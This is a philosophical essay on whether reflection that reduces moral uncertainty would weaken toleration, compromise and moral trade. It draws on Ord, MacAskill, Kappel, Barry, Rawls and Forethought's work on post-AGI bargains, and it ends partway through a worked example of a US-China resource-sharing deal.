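# Does Reducing Moral Uncertainty Threaten Compromise and Moral Trade?

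## What is the worry about losing moral uncertainty?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about ordinary facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the case of someone who has £20 to spend. She may know exactly how many children a gift of malaria nets would protect, and still not know whether she has a duty to buy the nets or may go out to dinner instead. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think such doubt is the norm, because ethics is hard and people disagree widely about it.

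Most philosophical work on moral uncertainty is about what one uncertain person should do, but uncertainty also affects how people treat each other. Someone who thinks her opponents might be right has some reason to leave them alone, to give their view a little weight in her own choices, and to compromise with them rather than try to beat them. If everyone thought much harder about ethics and became more certain without agreeing any more than before, these reasons would weaken, and conflict might become more likely.

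Philosophers call this sort of thinking "reflection," which means extended reasoning, discussion and learning aimed at improving one's moral views. Some propose a "long reflection," a period in which humanity works on moral questions before it does anything irreversible. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges 2026) traces the idea from 2018, when MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, to 2026, when some people in the field think AI could shorten the process to weeks or months. However long it takes, it matters whether reflection would leave people more or less able to live with one another.

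### Victoria and Paul

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) tells a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of what animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. He eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient, and as a contractualist (roughly, someone who grounds morality in principles that people could justify to one another) he doesn't think animals matter morally. Each finds the other's priorities frustrating, so they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other about it once a year.

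Both are better off by their own moral standards. Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year goes to the poor. Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to such causes, pays a modest sum and roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. The definition doesn't cover every trade that both parties think improves the world. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, each may think the world is better for it, but the swap works because they need different things, and it would work just as well if they agreed about everything in ethics.

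Neither friend in Ord's story needs to have doubts, but suppose Paul does. He has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.4 in the view that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and 0.6 in his old view that it is harmless. *Wheeling and dealing*, a paper from the Happier Lives Institute, uses a case with the same numbers and concludes that, intuitively, he should order the salad. This would be moral hedging, which means giving weight in his own choices to a view he thinks is probably wrong. Elizabeth Harman opposes moral hedging, but in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) she fairly explains its appeal by comparing it to a homeowner buying fire insurance even though she believes her house won't burn down.

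The usual rule for hedging is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory, and the rule weights each theory's score by one's credence in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of eating meat scores 100 points below a year without it on the view that animals matter, and 1 point above on Paul's old view. If his credence in the animal view is 0.4, he loses 40 expected points by eating meat and gains 0.6. If reflection makes him 95 percent sure that animals don't matter, he still loses 5 points and gains only 0.95, so he keeps avoiding meat. Because the possible wrong is so much larger than the possible gain, he stops hedging and goes back to meat only when he is nearly certain that animals don't matter, with a credence in the animal view below 1 in 101, or about 1 percent.

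That sum assumes that the 100 and the 1 are in the same units. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, a theory may specify how large one difference in choiceworthiness is relative to another and still leave the unit arbitrary. Multiplying all its numbers by the same positive constant doesn't change the theory. But if we divide the animal view's numbers by ten, Paul's threshold rises from about 1 percent to about 9 percent, and the man who is 95 percent sure now eats the steak. Some theories only rank the options. The numerical examples in later sections assume that the values of rival moral views fit on one scale. That assumption is convenient but contestable, and for a reader who rejects it, the figures show only the structure of an argument.

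Trade between two people requires less, because they don't need a common unit for comparing their moral views. Paul only has to prefer the deal to no deal on his view, and Victoria on hers. Ord points out another difference. A morally uncertain person who compares options using several theories is much like two people bargaining, and some philosophers even model such a person's mind as a parliament of moral views. But that person has no equivalent of the default outcome that bargainers get if they walk away.

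Two more terms need a bigger quarrel than the one these friends have. Suppose Victoria could get meat banned in the town where they both live. If she thinks eating it wrong, has the votes, and holds back, that is toleration: not suppressing conduct or beliefs one thinks wrong, although one could. Suppose instead that the vote would be close, and the two camps agree beforehand to ban factory-farmed meat and leave the rest alone. That is a compromise, a settlement in which each side accepts less than it wants and avoids a contest for everything. (The original deal between the friends is not one, since they were never in a contest.)

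Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, uses a numerical example to compare fighting with compromise. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. If they fight, each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, and a 50% chance of losing everything, which it values at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. If the welfarists instead remove only the animals the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, each side might get an outcome it values at 60 for certain. Here too, compromise can benefit both sides even if neither has any doubt about its moral views.

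### Doubt about right, doubt about power, and disagreement

Doubt about what is right, doubt about who will hold power, and disagreement between people can each exist without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Losing moral doubt is dangerous only if disagreement remains. Suppose Victoria puts the chance that animals matter at 0.6 and Paul puts it at 0.4. They disagree, but each can easily imagine being wrong. If reflection moves her to 0.99 and him to 0.01, their views have sharpened, meaning that they have become both more confident and further apart. If it moves both of them to 0.99, they have lost just as much doubt but no longer disagree. An argument for the worry therefore has to show both that people will lose doubt and that they will continue to disagree.

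Uncertainty about power is separate from moral uncertainty, and it can also give people a reason to compromise. If both sides had been equally likely to win the vote on meat, Victoria would have had a reason to settle beforehand even with no moral doubts. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sorts possible deals by whether the parties are unsure who will get the larger share of future resources, how large the total will be, or which moral and theoretical claims will turn out to be right. Two dogmatic governments could strike a deal over shares if neither knew which of them would dominate, and reflecting on ethics would not settle that question. Conversely, a sudden shift in power could remove the stronger side's self-interested reason to bargain without changing anyone's moral doubts.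 Anyone who blames moral confidence for a collapse in bargaining would therefore first need to rule out a shift in power.

### The argument, step by step

With those distinctions in place, the worry comes to this:

1. Doubt about their own moral views gives people reasons to tolerate others, to hedge and to strike bargains.
2. Reflection reduces that doubt.
3. It does so without bringing people to the same view.
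4. What remains (self-interest, institutions, trade) does not fully replace doubt as a reason for restraint.
5. So reflection can raise the risk of conflict over the long-term future.

The long-term future raises the stakes. Some decisions may be very hard to reverse, so the winner of a contest could decide matters for everyone who comes later. The resources could also be vast. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses how groups with different values might divide up whole galaxies.

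No single source states this whole argument. The comparison between settling and fighting for everything comes from Tomasik, and the idea of moral trade comes from Ord. Forethought's 2025 essay argues for the third step. Its 2026 paper comes closest to the full worry, because it argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty and that people must therefore make them "early, or never". The paper also applies the first step on a large scale, arguing that a morally uncertain person should probably prefer a future with several value systems to one that bets everything on a single system. But the deal it considers most promising, an agreement between great powers such as the United States and China to share resources, depends on uncertainty about who will come out ahead.

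This conclusion is compatible with reflection being very good overall, and it holds only if reflection doesn't also give people new reasons for restraint. For instance, people who had reflected for a century might understand the harms of conflict much better than we do.

### Which premise each critic denies

Harman rejects the first premise because she rejects "Uncertaintism", the view that a person's moral doubts are crucially relevant to how she should act. If moral doubt is irrelevant to what Paul should do, he loses no good reason for restraint when he loses his doubt. But this is a claim about what people ought to do, and the worry can be based on what they actually do. If doubtful people are gentler with their opponents, losing the doubt is dangerous whether or not it gave them a good reason to be gentle.

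Another objection to the same premise concerns compromise in particular. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* reports the philosopher Simon May's view that there are only pragmatic reasons to compromise in politics, such as stability or expediency, and never principled ones. May doesn't extend this claim to private life, so it doesn't apply to Victoria and Paul. The paper argues against him that disagreement can support principled reasons. Neither position gives much support to the view that compromise depends on doubt. If May is right, political compromise rests on pragmatic reasons, and if the paper is right, it may rest on disagreement, which would remain even if people became more certain of their views.

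Tomasik's argument threatens the fourth premise, though it can also look like a criticism of the first. He writes that the case for compromise does not depend on giving other people's goals any intrinsic moral weight, and that it holds even if one is apprehensive about those goals. This shows that compromise does not require doubt, but doubt could still help. The fourth premise is threatened because, if self-interest is enough to make confident enemies settle, doubt never contributed much to compromise.

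Reflection may not make people surer, contrary to the second premise. Forethought observes that people today don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about moral facts. If that is right, many of them have little doubt to lose, and the early stages of reflection might well make them less sure. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, imagines an ideal setting for reflection in which you could find out what you would have valued if you had met the same ideas in a different city, or read the same philosophers in a different order. Learning that your deepest convictions depended on such things seems at least as likely to weaken them as to strengthen them.

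Those who expect different people to converge on the same moral view after reflection deny the third premise. They can point out that much moral disagreement comes from factual disagreements or reasoning errors, both of which reflection should reduce. Forethought accepts this but is still pessimistic, and compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in heading will leave them far apart. On this analogy, humanity has walked about ten metres so far. Torges's distinction between learning and changing one's values helps clarify the disagreement. Learning means coming to more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter, and it should tend to draw people together. It is hard to see why changing one's values would do the same unless there are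 moral facts to guide the change.

The fourth premise is probably the weakest part of the worry. Ord's trade depends on Victoria and Paul having different priorities, so they might have more to offer each other if she cared still more about animals and he cared still less. Forethought expects that the gains from trade between moral views could be enormous, especially where the views are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build one society whose members are blissful and wise. The same essay also describes what could undermine these gains. On some views, twice the resources is always worth twice as much, and people who hold two such views may find little to exchange. A group could also use its exact knowledge of what its rivals value to make threats against them.

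## Why would doubt make people tolerant, and is doubt necessary?

Paul's doubts about meat gave him a reason to order the salad. Toleration needs something more, because it concerns what he does about other people's dinners. Philosophers have described several ways of getting from doubt to restraint, and they all work for some people in some situations. None of them is reliable, though, and doubt can even make people less tolerant. (Whether doubtful people in fact compromise more is a question for the experiments discussed later.)

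### Weighing moral views by their stakes

On the rule from Paul's case, maximising expected choiceworthiness, a person should choose the option A with the highest value of

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A).

Here p₁ is her credence in the first moral theory, CW₁(A) is how choiceworthy A is on that theory, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other theories she takes seriously.

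MacAskill and colleagues use the example of Susan, who has to decide how to use some medicine. She has a credence of 0.5 in the view that the welfare of chimpanzees matters a lot, and 0.5 in the view that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a middle option is slightly wrong on both. If we score an extreme wrong as −100 and a slight one as −10, the extreme options each have an expected score of −50, and the middle option has −10. Susan should take the middle option even though she is certain that it is wrong. Her choice looks very much like a compromise between two people, although she makes it alone.

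People with doubts don't have to respond to them like this. Someone could instead act on the moral theory she finds most likely, without hedging, a rule called My Favourite Theory. She would then act the same way with 51 percent credence in that theory as with 99 percent, so becoming more certain of it wouldn't change how she treats her opponents. MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule, partly because its results depend on how one counts theories. Someone with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a rival would have to switch to the rival if she noticed that her utilitarianism came in two versions, each with 30 percent. They also point out that, on a simple version of the rule, a man split 50:50 between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. They mean this as an objection to the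 rule, but it also shows that someone can be as uncertain as possible about a question and still be a danger to people who disagree with him.

Acting on expected choiceworthiness can make people tolerant, so the first premise of the worry is right in some cases. Suppose Victoria has enough votes to ban meat in her town. If animals matter, the ban would do 100 points of good. If they don't, it would coerce people for nothing, which we can count as 200 points of harm. With a credence of 0.6 that animals matter, she expects 60 points of good and 80 of harm, so she doesn't impose the ban. If reflection raises her credence to 0.99, she expects 99 points of good and 2 of harm, so she does.

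But the result depends on how bad needless coercion is. If it counts for 50 points rather than 200, anyone whose credence in the animal view is above one third should support the ban. Paul's credence is 0.4, so he expects the ban to do 40 points of good and 30 of harm. He should vote for it even though he thinks eating steak is probably harmless. If he became confident in his old view, he would stop supporting the ban.

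In extreme cases, a view that someone thinks is almost certainly false can determine what she does. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) describes a donor who is confident that she should give to a malaria charity, where her gift would save a child's life. She then sees evidence that the "Against Hell Foundation" reliably converts people to a religion she barely believes in, which holds that saving a soul is worth astronomically more than saving a life. If she maximises expected value, even a tiny credence in that religion could be enough to make her give to the foundation instead. A ruler could reason in the same way about heretics. If there is a small chance that they lead their neighbours to eternal damnation, the expected harm of tolerating them is enormous, and he could ignore it only if he were certain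 that there was no hell.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie but has 1 percent credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Even at 1 percent, the infinite wrong outweighs the ten lives. They reply that infinite values cause the same problem when people are uncertain about ordinary facts, since nobody should be certain that there is no heaven, and that no wholly satisfactory solution exists there. They also suggest that absolutist theories might only rank the options, in which case there is no infinite value to multiply by Doug's credence.

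Expected choiceworthiness is also bad at sharing. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children abroad is worth five times as much as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory on which the soup kitchens are worth five times as much. If d is the percentage she spends on deworming, the expected choiceworthiness of her gift is

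0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d,

which keeps rising until d is 100. All the money goes to deworming, and the view in which she has 40 percent credence gets nothing. Susan could hedge because she had a middle option that was nearly as good as the best on both views. Jane has no such option, because on each of her theories every dollar moved from one charity to the other makes the same difference as the last.

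### Letting the views bargain

Many people feel that Jane should divide her money. One way to get that result is to treat the moral views she finds plausible as negotiators. Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament of moral theories as a metaphor, not an exact method. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and in their preferred version an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) instead used the mathematics of bargaining in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

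Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a marketplace. Each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and can spend it alone or make deals with the other representatives. Jane's representatives have nothing to trade, so she gives 60 percent to deworming and 40 percent to soup kitchens.

Deals become possible when the theories would otherwise work against each other. Suppose instead that Jane is split evenly between total utilitarianism, on which extra happy people make the world better, and anti-natalism, on which it is better not to bring people into existence. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, her gift has these scores on the two theories:

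CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on her own favourite, the effects cancel out and the score is 0 on both theories. If they spend everything on nets, the score is 3 on both. To choose between possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here that means spending everything on nets, which gives a product of 3 × 3 = 9. The method also tends to favour even splits, since gains of 4 and 4 (a product of 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (a product of 12).

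This approach resists fanaticism. If we multiply all of one theory's numbers by ten, every product is also multiplied by ten and the same deal wins, so a theory gets no extra influence from having higher stakes. *Wheeling and dealing* gives the example of someone with 10 percent credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large part of what they have. With internal bargaining, she ends up giving away roughly 10 percent, whereas expected choiceworthiness would push her towards doing everything Singer asks.

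Bargaining is probably closest to the way accommodating people behave, but it has trouble with indivisible choices. For Paul's dinner, *Wheeling and dealing* rejects both a lottery and a mixed plate of meat and salad, because they ignore how much more is at stake on one view than on the other. Its solution is a deal over time, in which Paul eats the salad now and later does something his other view favours, such as extra charity work. It is hard to think of a suitable later favour when the choice is whether to start a war.

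The representative of a view with very little credence has very little to bargain with. If one representative has £1,000 and the other has £1, the first may prefer to do what she wants and let the second work against her. On the expected value rule, Paul went back to eating meat all at once, when he was nearly certain. In a marketplace, the animal view's share of his charitable budget would shrink along with his credence in that view as he reflected, from 40 percent to 5 percent to 1 percent. So people who bargain with themselves might become less accommodating as soon as they started to become more certain.

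A bigger problem is that this bargaining goes on in one person's head, and only the views she finds plausible take part. Suppose Victoria can't decide whether animals matter because they suffer or because they have rights, and she gives no credence to Paul's contractualism. She is very uncertain about ethics, but all her delegates vote to ban meat.

### Disagreement as evidence

Victoria might take Paul's view more seriously if she treated his disagreement as evidence that she was wrong. Philosophers call this epistemic modesty. In *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, Klemens Kappel imagines two people, Adele and Betty, who disagree about a moral question such as abortion. Each knows all the arguments, has a reply to every objection, and knows that the other is just as thoughtful and well prepared. At least one of them must have weighed the arguments wrongly, and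 neither can be sure it was the other, so Kappel concludes that both should become less confident. He allows exceptions, such as when someone has good reason to distrust the source of an opponent's convictions. In a bitter conflict, people might apply that exception to nearly everyone on the other side.

If this is right, sharpened views would often be a mistake. People who reflected for a long time and found that equally careful people had reached very different conclusions would have a strong reason to doubt themselves, however good their own arguments looked. But they might stay confident anyway. Kappel notes that professional philosophers sometimes feel entitled to great confidence in views they know their peers reject.

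Even if Adele does become less confident, this may not give her a reason to compromise. Simon May argued in 2005 that it doesn't. He imagines a supporter of abortion rights who is right about the best policy, which is about to be adopted through a legitimate procedure. Because she is fallible, she has a reason to be less sure of her position, but she should be equally unsure of any position halfway between hers and her opponents'. Knowing that she is fallible also doesn't help her identify which part of her view is wrong. May calls this kind of doubt "normatively inert." He also rejects the idea that she owes her opponents a compromise out of respect, since she can show respect by taking their arguments seriously and working with them on other matters.

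Kappel accepts much of this. If disagreement lowers Adele's confidence in her view from 0.9 to 0.6, she still finds it more likely than any intermediate position. Even if her confidence fell to 0.5, she might think Betty's view overwhelmingly likely to be false, because both of them could be wrong. And if both women gave each view a probability of 0.5, they would have the same opinions and nothing to compromise about.

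He then adds what he calls the Reduced Weight Principle: someone who becomes less confident in a moral commitment should give less weight to the considerations it identifies. Adele and Betty also share some commitments, such as respect, inclusion and reciprocity, that their disagreement doesn't affect. As the disputed considerations lose weight, the shared ones count for relatively more, and they may favour a compromise. Suppose Adele's disputed view would favour her own policy by 10 points if she were certain of it, and the shared commitments favour a middle policy by 7. Her own policy wins by 9 to 7 if her credence in the disputed view is 0.9, but the middle policy wins by 7 to 6 if it falls to 0.6.

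People may still disagree after reflection, but in Kappel's argument disagreement gives them a reason to compromise only by lowering their confidence. If Adele's confidence rose to 0.99 despite Betty's disagreement, she would go back to her own policy. If May is right, doubt never gave people a principled reason to compromise, so they don't lose one when they lose their doubts. If the two sides share commitments that favour meeting halfway, Kappel's argument gives more support than May's to the worry that reducing moral uncertainty threatens compromise.

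### What people think morality is

How people respond to doubt may also depend on their metaethics, meaning their view of what moral claims are and whether any are true. *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) describes a different motive for openness on each of several metaethical views. Moral realists, who believe there is a moral truth, can be unsure what it is and try to learn from people who disagree. Tomasik thinks moral disagreement would in theory disappear if everyone were a realist, knew what everyone else believed, and was modest about where their own starting assumptions came from. People would still have doubts, but they would have no altruistic reason to fight.

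Anti-realists don't believe in a moral truth, but they often trust what they would want if they knew more, had wider experience and thought more clearly. Other people's values then give them some idea of what they might come to want. Relativists think that no moral view is more right than another and that everyone may act on their own view, perhaps with some limits on serious harm, so they have no reason to force their views on anyone.

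Reflection would affect these motives differently. The realist's motive lasts only as long as her doubt. The anti-realist's lasts until she has worked out what her idealised self wants. If her neighbour's idealised self wants something different, she then has nothing more to learn from him about what hers wants. Tomasik accepts that this kind of idealisation wouldn't guarantee harmony between groups, since people can do it in many ways and reach different conclusions. The relativist's motive could remain after reflection because it doesn't depend on doubt.

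Tomasik also explains how both realism and anti-realism can lead to conflict. Realists have persecuted people because they thought they had the truth, though he adds that most people in history have been realists, so we can't easily tell whether non-realists would have behaved better. Anti-realists may decide that if moral attitudes are arbitrary, they might as well push for what they want. They may then be no more troubled by human opponents than by an imaginary creature that cares only about sorting pebbles. Or they may feel sympathy for their opponents, because they could easily have ended up with their opponents' brains.

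*The culture of toleration in diverse societies* (McKinnon and Castiglione, 2003) argues that relativist moral scepticism can't establish where toleration should stop. It also can't support toleration consistently, because "be tolerant" becomes one more relative claim. A relativist would have little basis for objecting to someone whose own morality required him to persecute heretics.

Tomasik advises encouraging people to value convergence rather than promoting realism, which he thinks is confused, or pure anti-realism. If deep ecologists and animal welfarists each came to care half about nature and half about animals, they would choose roughly the policies that two equally powerful factions would have agreed on. Both sides should welcome this change if the new mix of values roughly matched their existing power. Bargains between confident opponents might need institutions that can enforce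 a contract far into the future, but this change would not.

### Too uncertain to impose

The political philosopher Brian Barry made doubt part of his theory of justice. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he asks which rules nobody could reasonably reject if everyone wanted to find rules that the others could accept too. Voorhoeve's *Mill and Barry on the Foundations of Liberal Rights* explains that this test achieves little on its own, because a conservative Catholic could claim that it is reasonable to reject liberal institutions for weakening the true faith. Barry answers that nobody can justifiably be certain enough of a conception of the good (a view of what makes a life go well) to impose it on people who reject it. His evidence is that leading thinkers have long argued for many such conceptions without reaching a consensus, even in good conditions for rational inquiry. People should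 therefore judge institutions by how well they provide things that are useful on a wide range of views, such as basic rights, health, income and education.

Barry had criticised John Stuart Mill for basing liberal rights on the value of autonomy, which many citizens don't accept. Voorhoeve thinks Barry's scepticism has the same defect. The Second Vatican Council taught that everyone can know certain religious truths "with solid certitude", and a Catholic who believes this can't agree that nobody is entitled to be certain. Caney (1996) objects in *Impartiality and Liberal Neutrality* that some ways of life are plainly not worthwhile, such as a life devoted entirely to money, status and mixing with the famous. If people can be confident about that, Barry can't appeal to a general uncertainty about the good.

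The argument also seems to undercut itself. If nobody can be sure enough of her convictions to enforce them, then nobody can be sure enough of toleration to enforce it, as a tolerant state must when a mob attacks a minority. A defender of Barry could reply that people need more certainty to impose a way of life than to leave others alone. That is reasonable, but it relies on a presumption against coercion, which doubt doesn't supply. In Barry's case, the presumption comes from equality. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, says Barry's argument combines scepticism with the claim that people are moral equals, and reports that Barry acknowledged equality as a premise.

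Without such a premise, sceptics can end up supporting repression. Tuck (1988), in *Scepticism and toleration in the seventeenth century*, argues that scepticism often went together with ideological repression in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. He accepts that the link between doubt and toleration is natural from a very long perspective, as in the familiar account in which Europeans had to lose their strong religious beliefs before they would tolerate heretics. Sceptics probably reasoned that if nobody knows which creed is true, nobody can be sure of losing the truth by conforming to the official one, and a ruler who fears civil war has a practical reason to demand conformity. Fear of civil war could also persuade people who weren't sceptics. After the disorders of the English Revolution, the young John Locke agreed with Thomas Hobbes that religious uniformity was necessary,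 and he came round to toleration only in the late 1660s.

### Toleration without doubt

Rulers learned from Europe's wars of religion how damaging persecution could be, without having to doubt their own faith. Tomasik suggests that people came to value religious tolerance partly in response to these wars. Formal agreements such as the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, also contributed, and he notes that such agreements can produce moral values as well as result from them. If so, people may first have stopped fighting because the losses were too great, and only later come to think that fighting was wrong.

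Political theorists call an arrangement that rests on such calculations a modus vivendi. Each side keeps to it because fighting would be worse. McKinnon and Castiglione point out that a group no longer needs tolerance once it is strong enough to impose its views and keep the peace. The Edict of Nantes, for example, gave French Protestants, the Huguenots, a measure of toleration in 1598. Goldie writes in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that when Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, thousands fled, and many of those who stayed faced torture, enslavement or death. Suffering persecution didn't reliably make people tolerant either. Goldie notes that English Presbyterians, who had suffered under the Church of England, loudly demanded the suppression of the radical Puritan sects during the Civil Wars.

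The revocation may have had nothing to do with Catholics becoming surer of their faith. *Between Domination and Justice* describes toleration by royal edict as a permission that the authorities grant on their own terms to people who remain second-class citizens and depend on the monarch for protection. Because the king alone can grant this permission, he can also withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

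John Rawls wanted toleration to rest on something more stable than a balance of power. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he contrasts a modus vivendi with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for moral reasons that fit their own view. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both support freedom of conscience this way, and each would keep supporting it even if their side became strong enough to do without it.

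Rawls also explains how people can take their opponents seriously without doubting themselves. Moral questions involve complicated evidence and vague concepts, and people weigh the considerations differently because they have led different lives. He calls these difficulties the burdens of judgment and expects them to keep reasonable people disagreeing in any free society. Someone who accepts this can think her opponents are wrong without thinking they are stupid or wicked. Rawls doesn't ask her to become less sure of her own view. If he did, many religious believers couldn't join the consensus.

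Persecutors have often claimed that their victims would agree with them if they used their reason properly. McKinnon and Castiglione conclude that if the free use of reason leads people to different views, this claim is no excuse for coercion, whatever the balance of power. A group that felt certain after a century of reflection would probably be tempted to make the same claim about everyone else.

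Rawls's account may not exclude doubt entirely. If Victoria accepts that Paul has reasoned as well as she has, Kappel would ask why she is still so confident. In the same passage, the Second Vatican Council also taught that people can know these religious truths "with ease". A Catholic who believes that can't easily attribute religious disagreement to honest difficulties of judgment, as Rawls does.

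Respect for persons may be a simpler basis for toleration. Victoria can be certain that Paul is wrong and still think that he is entitled to run his own life. This kind of toleration doesn't require doubt or depend on who has more power. But respect is a moral view as well, and people could abandon it after reflection. It also gives limited protection when people disagree about who deserves respect. If Victoria becomes certain that animals have rights, she can respect Paul as much as ever and still think that his eating steak isn't a private matter.

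## Which bargains are possible only before the answer is known?

Some bargains between groups with different values work like insurance. The parties have to be unsure about the same thing and sign before they find out, but they don't have to tolerate or respect each other. Before a storm, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, because she would rather pay a small premium than risk losing her home, and he can spread the risk over many houses. After the storm, they both know who would pay whom, so one of them will refuse. The worry that reflection threatens compromise is most precise when applied to bargains of this kind.

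What they are unsure about is often not ethics, though, and moral reflection threatens only some of these bargains.

### When news comes too early

Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that public information can make everyone's prospects worse. In his example, people own claims to corn that pay out in only one state of the world, such as a wet year. If someone announced next year's weather before the market opened, some people's claims would rise sharply in value and others' would become worthless. Risk-averse people dislike that gamble, so they would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

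An example in the appendix to Forethought's 2026 paper quantifies this kind of loss. Two people each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units of resources or 25, and one does well exactly when the other does badly. Each person's utility is the square root of her resources, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to pool their resources and split them equally, each gets 62.5 units for certain, which gives her a utility of about 7.9. Now suppose they are farmers, one whose field does well in wet years and one whose field does well in dry years. If they hear a reliable forecast before agreeing, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 7.5.

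The 0.4 is an ex ante gain, meaning an improvement in each party's prospects as judged before anyone knows the outcome. Whatever the outcome, the deal will leave one farmer poorer, but that doesn't mean she was wrong to sign it.

Hirshleifer makes two qualifications that matter for moral reflection. If people have already traded, the news does no harm. And if they can act on the news, for instance by planting a different crop, it has value that must be weighed against the lost insurance. Moral knowledge is useful in this way, since Paul could stop eating animals if he found out that they matter. So the result shows one way reflection can do harm, which people could avoid by signing an agreement first, but it doesn't show that reflection is bad on balance.

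His argument also implies that people who confidently disagree may pay to learn the answer sooner, even though people who share a doubt may pay to delay it. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to hold, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners are each sure that their own horse will win, and each expects to make $90 by betting on it. None of them would pay for the race alone, but together they will.

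### Choosing rules before knowing who will win

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock apply a similar idea to politics in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose Victoria and Paul's town is writing a charter and must decide how many votes a ban should require. If any one resident could order a ban, everyone would suffer from other people's bans. If a ban needed unanimous consent, nobody would suffer from a ban she opposed, but agreement would be very hard to reach because each resident could hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock think a rational person would choose the rule that minimizes the combined burden of suffering from other people's bans and reaching agreement.

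Buchanan and Tullock expect people to agree more easily on a rule like this than on any particular ban. A resident can't tell whether she will win or lose the many votes to come, so it is in her interest to choose a rule that would suit a typical resident. They compare her to someone discussing the rules of a game before playing it. People who agree on terms before they know whom the terms will favour are behind a "veil of uncertainty", a phrase Brennan and Buchanan coined in 1985. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a column about their book, accepts that this uncertainty makes agreement on rules much easier, but leaves open whether it could ever produce unanimity.

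Moral doubt can make it harder for people to predict which rules will favour them. If Victoria thinks she might agree with Paul in ten years, she doesn't know whether she will then want bans to be easy or hard to pass. If she is sure she will always vote for the animals, and sees that most of her neighbours will too, she can work out which rule suits her side. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp class, racial or religious divisions, if people can predict the coalitions and one coalition already has a clear advantage. They caution against overstating this limit, because coalitions tend not to last when people can move between groups. Moral camps are a harder case because people mostly leave them by changing their minds, which they would do less often if they were more certain of their views.

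Still, even two dogmatic camps could agree on a fair charter if neither knew which of them would be larger in thirty years.

### Two powers and 10,000 units

In a 2026 Forethought paper, Fin Moorhouse looks for bargains that people could make before or early in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress. The paper describes three kinds of deal: over relative shares, over material stakes (the total), and over normative stakes (moral or theoretical claims). None of them requires the parties to disagree about the odds.

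The main example of a deal about shares is between the United States and China. Suppose both governments think that, without a deal, one of them will get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. The paper assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, meaning they value each tenfold increase in resources equally. With logarithms to base 10, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0.

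At even odds, each power's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. The gamble is therefore worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000.

If one side has a probability p of winning, its expected utility is 4p, and the gamble is worth 10,000^p units to it. The other side's gamble is worth 10,000^(1−p). A deal has to give each side at least that much, and whatever remains is the surplus:

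S(p) = 10,000 − 10,000^p − 10,000^(1−p).

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

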